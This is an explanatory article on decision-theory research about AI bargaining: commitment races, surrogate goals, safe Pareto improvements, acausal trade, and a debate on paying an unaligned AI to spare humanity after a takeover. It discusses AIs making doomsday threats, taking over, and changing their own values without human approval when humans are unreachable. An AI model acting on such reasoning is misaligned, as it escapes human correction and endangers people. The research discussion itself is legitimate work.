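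*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Martín Soto, 2024) disputes the view that updateless agents can escape such races by acting as if they had made the right commitments all along. Faville cites this post and commented on a draft of it. In Chicken, a driver who first checks what the other will do, and swerves if necessary, never crashes but encourages the other to go straight. Ignoring the other's choice preserves the power to influence it but risks a crash. If two updateless drivers each start out expecting a timid opponent, they will both go straight and crash.

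Defenders of updatelessness reply that learning something should never hurt a rational agent, because it can choose not to use what it learns. Soto answers that the agent must either base that choice on the information, which gives its opponent something to exploit, or choose without regard to the information, in which case it has gained nothing by learning.

DiGiovanni has since tried to explain exactly why agents that can make conditional commitments might still clash. In DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Alice and Bob each submit a computer program to bargain for them. Bob has three ways to avoid a clash:

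- He can look at Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice has an incentive to add a clause that raises her demand if Bob looked first, since looking suggests that he means to adapt.
- He can submit a program that lowers his demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. Alice can add a clause that takes advantage of this too.
- He can count on Alice to reason as he does and so arrive at a compatible demand. But agents who accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts.

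DiGiovanni claims only that none of the three methods guarantees peace, not that a clash is inevitable. He also criticises the standard assumption that rational players reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others. Players can reach one reliably only if they know a lot about each other's strategies, and in a commitment race they have a reason to avoid learning them. Past behaviour may not be much help in predicting those strategies either, because earlier dealings probably involved lower stakes.

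### Safe Pareto improvements and surrogate goals

Agents that cannot be sure of agreeing might still make disagreement less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) for this purpose in 2022. An SPI leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with, and does not require them to agree on what is fair.

The oldest example is the surrogate goal, which Oesterheld and Tobias Baumann developed at CLR. An agent deliberately adopts a new goal that is otherwise unimportant to it, such as keeping someone from pressing a harmless button, so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about.

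Suppose Bob threatens to burn down Alice's house unless she gives him something worth 5 units to each of them. The house is worth 100 units to Alice, burning it would cost Bob 10, and Alice gives in 80 per cent of the time. On average, Alice loses 24 units and Bob gains 2. Now suppose Alice comes to care about a button not being pressed, and gives in equally often when Bob threatens to press it. Pressing it would cost Bob only 9 units, so he prefers this threat. He demands as much as before and gets it as often, but when Alice refuses, he presses the button instead of burning down her house. Alice's average loss, measured by what she originally cared about, falls to 4 units, and Bob's average gain rises to 2.2.

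The scheme depends on Bob believing that Alice has really adopted the new goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) considers the case where he thinks it is a trick. He then threatens the house, and because Alice still cares about it, she is no worse off than if she had never adopted the new goal.

In his comment, Faville mentions another reason for optimism, an argument that agents who are transparent to each other should be able to avoid most of the harm from executed threats even if they cannot stop others from making threats. The post he links is most likely Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (July 2024). It summarises a paper later published as DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

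They prove that, under certain conditions, each agent will want to adopt a strategy that guarantees everyone at least the value of their least preferred efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is to be the only one who swerves, which is worth −1, so the guarantee would replace a crash worth −100 to each driver with something worth at least −1. In the ultimatum game it would add almost nothing, because a refusal already leaves each player about as well off as their worst possible split would.

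Macé and colleagues assume that the agents commit independently, that each can verify the other's strategy, for example by reading its source code, and that neither expects the other to bargain harder because it has adopted the new strategy. The result supports Faville's claim about executed threats but does not answer their objection. Agents can still make threats, and a target may end up no better off than if it had surrendered.

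### The current research agenda

CLR now wants to make sure that AI systems and their developers do not accidentally rule out SPIs. In the Safe Pareto Improvements agenda, DiGiovanni says that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs anyway, but that the stakes are large enough to justify making this more likely. In his example, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under an SPI called renegotiation, both keep their demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices, which makes the conflict less destructive.

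An AI might refuse even this if it suspected that the other side would use the safety net to demand more. DiGiovanni therefore looks for ways to ensure that an agent's demands stay the same whether or not its counterpart takes part. Under one proposed standard, the agent's demand must match what it would have demanded if the counterpart had declined. Under a second, it must match what the agent would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would decline. An agent that always asks for 60 per cent, but would have asked for only 50 per cent had it known, meets the first standard and fails the second. DiGiovanni has not settled whether agents need to meet both.

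This agenda credits Faville and Lukas Finnveden with an objection to the 2025 paper. DiGiovanni and colleagues had argued that an agent that declines an SPI has no reason to bargain harder against those who accept, because doing so would disqualify it from the safer fallback they offer. This argument assumes that agents set their demands using detailed information about each other. Faville and Finnveden pointed out that an agent might avoid detailed information for fear of exploitation and rely on a crude signal, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. It might then take willingness to use SPIs as a sign of softness and demand more. As in Faville's earlier comment on threats, the problem arises when an agent has a reason not to look closely at the other. DiGiovanni plans to study how much the objection weakens the result.

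Timing is another open problem. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, because an agent that sets its demands first has less to fear from later threats. Developers could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals with a rule that seems sensible, such as one forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach a human.

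In 2023 Clifton reported that CLR was working with Oesterheld and Filip Sondej to implement surrogate goals in language models. CLR now plans experiments to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments, overlook SPIs where they would clearly help, or misunderstand what an SPI is, and whether reading material on SPIs improves their answers. DiGiovanni admits that evidence from today's models may not carry over to later ones. He has found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material, and CLR is building a benchmark to learn which parts of the research it can safely hand over to them.

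## Trade and cooperation between agents that cannot interact

Faville is also interested in agents that cannot interact, such as civilisations too far apart to ever exchange signals. Such agents might still help one another through acausal trade or evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### Acausal trade and ECL

In acausal trade, each agent models the other and acts on what it predicts. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips controls one galaxy and a civilisation that wants art controls another. The AI works out that the civilisation will make some paperclips if and only if it expects the AI to preserve some art. The AI then has a reason to preserve art, although neither side will ever see what the other did. For this to work, each must know roughly what the other wants and how it makes decisions, and must let its own behaviour depend on that knowledge.

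In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent promotes the values of distant agents because its choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose the same way. The agent needs some idea of what distant agents care about, but it does not have to pick out a partner or predict anyone in detail.

Whether that evidence is a reason to act depends on one's decision theory. For example, two near-copies of the same person could play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

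A causal decision theorist judges an act by its effects. Nothing a player does can change what the copy in the other room chooses, and defecting yields 2 more if the copy cooperates and 1 more if it defects, so a causal decision theorist defects. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what the player should expect on learning that they have chosen it. If the copy makes the same choice with probability r, a cooperator expects 3r and a defector expects r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever r is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, a cooperator expects 2.7 and a defector 1.4.

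Causal decision theory is incompatible with ECL for the same reason that it favors defecting. Someone who accepts causal decision theory might still help distant agents out of kindness, but would expect nothing in return. Evidential decision theory is compatible with ECL, and in a large enough universe even weak correlations between agents might make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose that by giving up 1 unit of what it values, an agent can give each of a thousand agents with different values 0.01 units of what they value, and that each of them can do the same. If its decision to help makes each of the others 20 percentage points more likely to help, it can expect 2 units back. It breaks even at 10 points and loses below that.

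### Paying an unaligned AI to spare humanity

Faville's most developed public argument about acausal trade is a long comment on Matolcsi's (2024) LessWrong post *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi proposed that humans in worlds where things went better could trade for humanity's survival in worlds where they went worse.

If humanity solves alignment and its descendants settle much of the universe, they could simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch what happens when an unaligned AI takes over. The descendants give the AI ten real planets if it leaves the simulated humans free and binds itself never to harm them, provided it does the binding before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real. An AI that refuses gets at most a server to run on. An unaligned AI that takes over the real Earth cannot tell whether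 it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to give up one planet for a chance at ten.

Despite the title, Matolcsi says this involves no trick and is basically the same as acausal trade. Some commenters thought the simulations were a distraction, because an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible should care only about how likely and how large the payment is. Matolcsi kept them in case the first AI to take over reasons less like an ideal trader. The simulations would also carry a moral risk, since the simulated people might suffer. Matolcsi would prefer those people to be unconscious or played by willing outsiders, but could not rule out that the AI itself would be sentient.

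Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, defended a version in which civilisations in humanity's position insure one another. Greenblatt thought that more than one in a thousand of them would probably keep control of their AI even if alignment was very hard, and that these could easily rescue the rest. Nate Soares restated the idea using numbers. If one civilisation in a thousand survives, survivors devote a millionth of their resources to rescues, and the AIs demand a thousand times the resources they give up in return, then failed civilisations can still expect about a trillionth of the universe to be used for them.

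Soares doubted that the payments would be this large. A person's 15 per cent estimate of humanity's chance of solving alignment reflects their own ignorance, and does not imply that humanity succeeds in 15 per cent of the worlds that branch off from this one. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches with different outcomes. Whether humanity succeeds may already be almost settled. If success required 75 quantum coin flips to land the right way, the surviving branches would have only 2^-75 of the total weight. Matolcsi's post quotes Soares as saying that the survivors would then struggle to buy the losers a single star with all the matter they had. Soares later explained that 2^-75 was the threshold for buying a star, not an estimate of humanity's chances.

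Greenblatt answered using Soares's own career as an example. If the risk of an AI takeover would be one part in ten billion higher had Soares never existed, and a little quantum randomness 35 years ago decided whether Soares was born, then a little luck can change the odds by far more than 2^-75 (about one in 4 × 10^22). Soares agreed that 75 lucky events fifty years ago would very likely have been enough, but guessed that 75 starting now would not be. Going further back in time includes more survivors, but they also have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about this one.

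Soares also objected that other traders might offer the AI a better deal. He thought it more likely that an AI would keep copies of people's minds and sell them to aliens it met, who might be kind or might want the copies for strange purposes.

### Faville's reply

Faville commented on the discussion in autumn 2024, in a personal capacity, while on CLR's staff. They first asked who would be making the trade. Present-day humans cannot make their decisions depend on those of distant aliens, and cannot rescue anyone. Faville argued that the trader is humanity's successor, probably an aligned AI, in the worlds where humanity builds one, though such worlds may not exist.

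Soares had suggested that capable civilisations would search reality for partners who could see them and respond to their decisions. An aligned AI could do both if it existed. But if there is an 85 per cent chance that humanity never builds it, a partner who deals only with agents that really exist will probably not deal with it.

Faville granted that someone buying insurance has a reason to be this strict. Insurance is meant to avoid a bad result *ex post*, so a risky deal is not much use however good it looks *ex ante*. But he expected an agent that mainly wants more resources to trade readily with partners who might have existed, for two reasons. Partners who badly want to reach some minimum, as many humans want to survive, may offer excellent terms. A larger pool of partners also lets the agent be choosier.

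The agent risks giving something up for a partner who turns out not to exist. The partner's offer has to make up for that risk, as the predictor's prize does in counterfactual mugging. Faville expected many offers to be good enough.

The amount an unaligned AI must receive to break even depends on the prior probability that the aligned AI exists. Suppose that probability is 0.15, and the unaligned AI gives up 1 unit in the other 85 per cent of cases. It breaks even if the aligned AI gives it 0.85/0.15 units, or about 5.7. At Matolcsi's rate of ten planets for one, it expects to gain 1.5 planets and lose 0.85. If the probability is 2^-75, it needs about 4 × 10^22 units to break even. Faville claimed that something close to the 85 per cent figure, not 2^-75, determines how much the aligned AI can give.

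Sparing humanity may require an AI to give up more than a planet, because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion into space. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI no more than a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thought people would easily be willing to give it a ten-millionth in compensation. At a probability of 0.15, the AI would need about 5.7 hundred-millionths to break even on a year's delay, which is less than Matolcsi thought people would offer, but at a probability of 2^-75 no offer would be enough.

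The aligned AI must also be willing to hand over the planets. Matolcsi worried that people who had safely reached the future would no longer want to give up planets for worlds that had failed, so he wanted to promise in advance. Other commenters doubted that anyone today can bind their successors. If the unaligned AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that an existing aligned AI would hand over the planets, the break-even offer doubles to about 11.3 planets, more than the ten Matolcsi proposed. Matolcsi called ten a made-up number and would adjust it as needed, but the doubt about whether the aligned AI would follow through applies to any offer.

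### Can a trader ignore how competent its makers were?

Soares had a deeper objection to the insurance scheme. To join it, a civilisation must decide without considering whether it is the sort that solves alignment. Soares compared the offer to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the fine print. Ignoring one's own competence is much harder than ignoring a distant digit of pi, which may be harmless, because competence is closely tied to the ability to reason at all.

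Faville thought this was probably right about humans or aliens deciding for themselves, but saw no reason it should apply to their AI. A brilliant AI could have had incompetent makers, or the other way round, so an AI can ignore its makers' competence without damaging its own reasoning.

Faville then divided the relevant facts into physical facts, which describe a civilisation's history, and logical facts, which determine what sort of AI a civilisation with that history is likely to build. Neither kind is informative without the other. Traders could therefore take account of the physical facts, up to about the present day, and ignore some of the logical facts that would reveal whether the civilisation succeeds. Faville considered this much like ignoring a digit of pi. The traders would discount the aligned AI's resources according to its prior probability of existing.

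This deals with the worry about competence better than with the choice of a prior. The 15 per cent figure is a human estimate made before anyone knows how alignment turns out, and Faville adopted it for simplicity. A superintelligent trader would know far more and would have to ignore enough of that knowledge to arrive at something like 15 per cent, but the argument gives no reason to ignore exactly that much. Soares noted that nobody yet has a good theory of how to be updateless about logical facts. Without one, the price could be anywhere between a few planets and more than all the survivors own.

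Some agents might also refuse on principle. Elsewhere in the discussion, one commenter said they care only about the real world and see no independent reason to act as if they also cared about worlds that do not exist. An unaligned AI with this view would take the planet. A second commenter found the view puzzling, since someone who holds it would sometimes want to bind their later self, who knows more about which world is real.

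### Why the trade might fail

Faville still expected many aliens and unaligned AIs to be interested. They answered the point about competing offers by observing that humanity's side would be offering terms that are very bad for itself. A trader could accept, make a profit and use the profit in later deals, so rescuing humanity would not have to displace anything else. But Faville also listed several ways in which this could go wrong:

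- The trader might have a better opportunity that demands all its resources at once, or one that depends on acting early.
- Finding agents like humanity's aligned AI might cost more than the deal is worth. Faville found this plausible for aliens with limited computing power, but not for an unaligned AI from Earth.
- Unaligned AIs from Earth might not be updateless. Even if all the updateless ones made the trade, that might not guarantee humanity's survival.
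- Each trade might make an agent's later trades more expensive, which would put off anyone planning a lot of them.
- The trader might strongly dislike doing what humanity wants.
- The aligned AI might restrict how the trader can use its payment, which would make the payment less valuable. Matolcsi's planets, for example, come with a ban on torturing sentient beings.

Soares argued that the right trading partner would be hard to identify. Unaligned AIs could want countless different things, and distant survivors would have to guess which AI had killed which civilisation. Each bit of information they lack halves the share of their spending that reaches the right AI. If they lack ten bits, a break-even payment of 5.7 units rises to about 5,800.

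Soares compared the survivors' task to reconstructing the history of a gas that once filled one corner of a box and has since spread out. Producing a plausible current arrangement of the particles is easy, but producing one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is far harder.

Matolcsi thought the errors would cancel out. If the survivors sample fairly from the AIs that humans might build, each AI can expect them to spend resources on its goals about as often as AIs with those goals take over. The AI also doesn't know which worlds are real. Suppose half of all civilisations solve alignment and each of these runs two simulations. Out of a hundred civilisations, fifty lose control to a real AI and the other fifty create a hundred simulated ones, so a new AI should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. Soares replied that the survivors could not sample fairly,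 and that most of their offers would be meant for AIs that never exist. Neither persuaded the other. Matolcsi proposed letting judges settle it for $100, and Soares was willing.

Matolcsi's answer works only if the survivors' guesses resemble the real distribution of AIs, and neither side had a way to measure how far off the guesses would be. If Soares is right, the resources needed to find partners are a bigger obstacle than Faville allowed.

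Faville guessed that, if humanity did not already survive misalignment in some way that took fewer resources, there was a 30 per cent chance that it would survive to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade. They gave 15 per cent to survival through something resembling ECL and 10 per cent to schemes that look similar but differ more substantially. These informal guesses should not be added together, because only the first is conditional and more than one kind of rescue could happen in the same world. Greenblatt's "wild guess" was that insurance schemes were 35 per cent likely to matter, or 20 per cent on Soares's more pessimistic view of alignment. He agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than trade to save humanity.

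Faville had higher priorities than survival. In a footnote, they said they had some selfish sympathy for increasing the share of people like us who end up in very good situations, but cared more about reducing the number in terrible ones, and still more about using any bargaining power humanity has for less parochial goals. They did not think working out insurance schemes was very important or urgent, but thought understanding the wider dynamics of acausal interactions could be.

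### Should anyone act on ECL?

Faville guesses that there is a 15 per cent chance that ECL or something like it will lead other agents to help humanity. This estimate does not settle whether people today should change what they do because of ECL, and Faville described themselves as "pretty uncertain" about how ECL works out. CLR once had a research programme devoted to ECL.

DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that ECL may not be able to guide action. This could be true for several reasons. In the example of the thousand agents, helping is worthwhile if it makes each of the others 20 percentage points more likely to help, but not if it makes them only 5 points more likely, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure. The agents whose choices are most like ours may also share our values, in which case they need no persuading. To help the rest, we would have to know what they want.

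Some cooperative policies do not depend on precise estimates. Making sure that a future AI can compromise with other value systems requires little sacrifice, and it lets a successor that knows more about the universe and who else is in it decide how much to compromise. This is a good reason to keep the option open, but a much weaker reason for individuals to give up their own priorities now for the sake of distant agents whose values they can only guess.

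### Decision theory research when time is short

Faville returned to the practical value of such research on 25 May 2026, as an independent researcher. *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures* (Dickens, 2026), from the same day, divided the future into three cases and asked what people who care about all sentient beings should work on in each. If superintelligence is a long way off, there is time for slow projects such as decision theory and moral philosophy. If it is close and alignment is going well, the priority is to make the AI care about sentient beings. If it is close and alignment is going badly, Dickens thought none of this other work would do any good, and recommended trying to pause AI, regulate it or make it safe.

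Faville's comment on the post disputed all three cases. A short period might still include a lot of research if AI systems do much of the thinking, so foundational questions need not wait for a slower future. This depends on the systems being good at that kind of thinking, and DiGiovanni's experience with current models is not encouraging.

Solving alignment would not guarantee that an aligned AI shapes the future. Someone could use an obedient AI to stage a coup. An aligned AI from Earth might also meet a more powerful alien AI, which would then determine what happens. In that case, Faville wrote, the long-term effects of Earth's AI matter only to the extent that they influence the alien AI's decisions. An AI that knows how to bargain and cooperate with a stronger agent might do more good than one that merely has the right values.

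Finally, Faville said that decision theory research could suggest ways to make an unaligned superintelligence behave better, even if nobody solves the full alignment problem, but did not specify any. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* describes one possible approach, improving how AI systems reason about decision theory and about handling harmful information. An AI that does not share human values might then at least avoid some destructive conflicts. But the same skills could make it better at threatening others, so researchers would need to know which parts of decision theory make conflict less likely before teaching decision theory to an AI they could not control.
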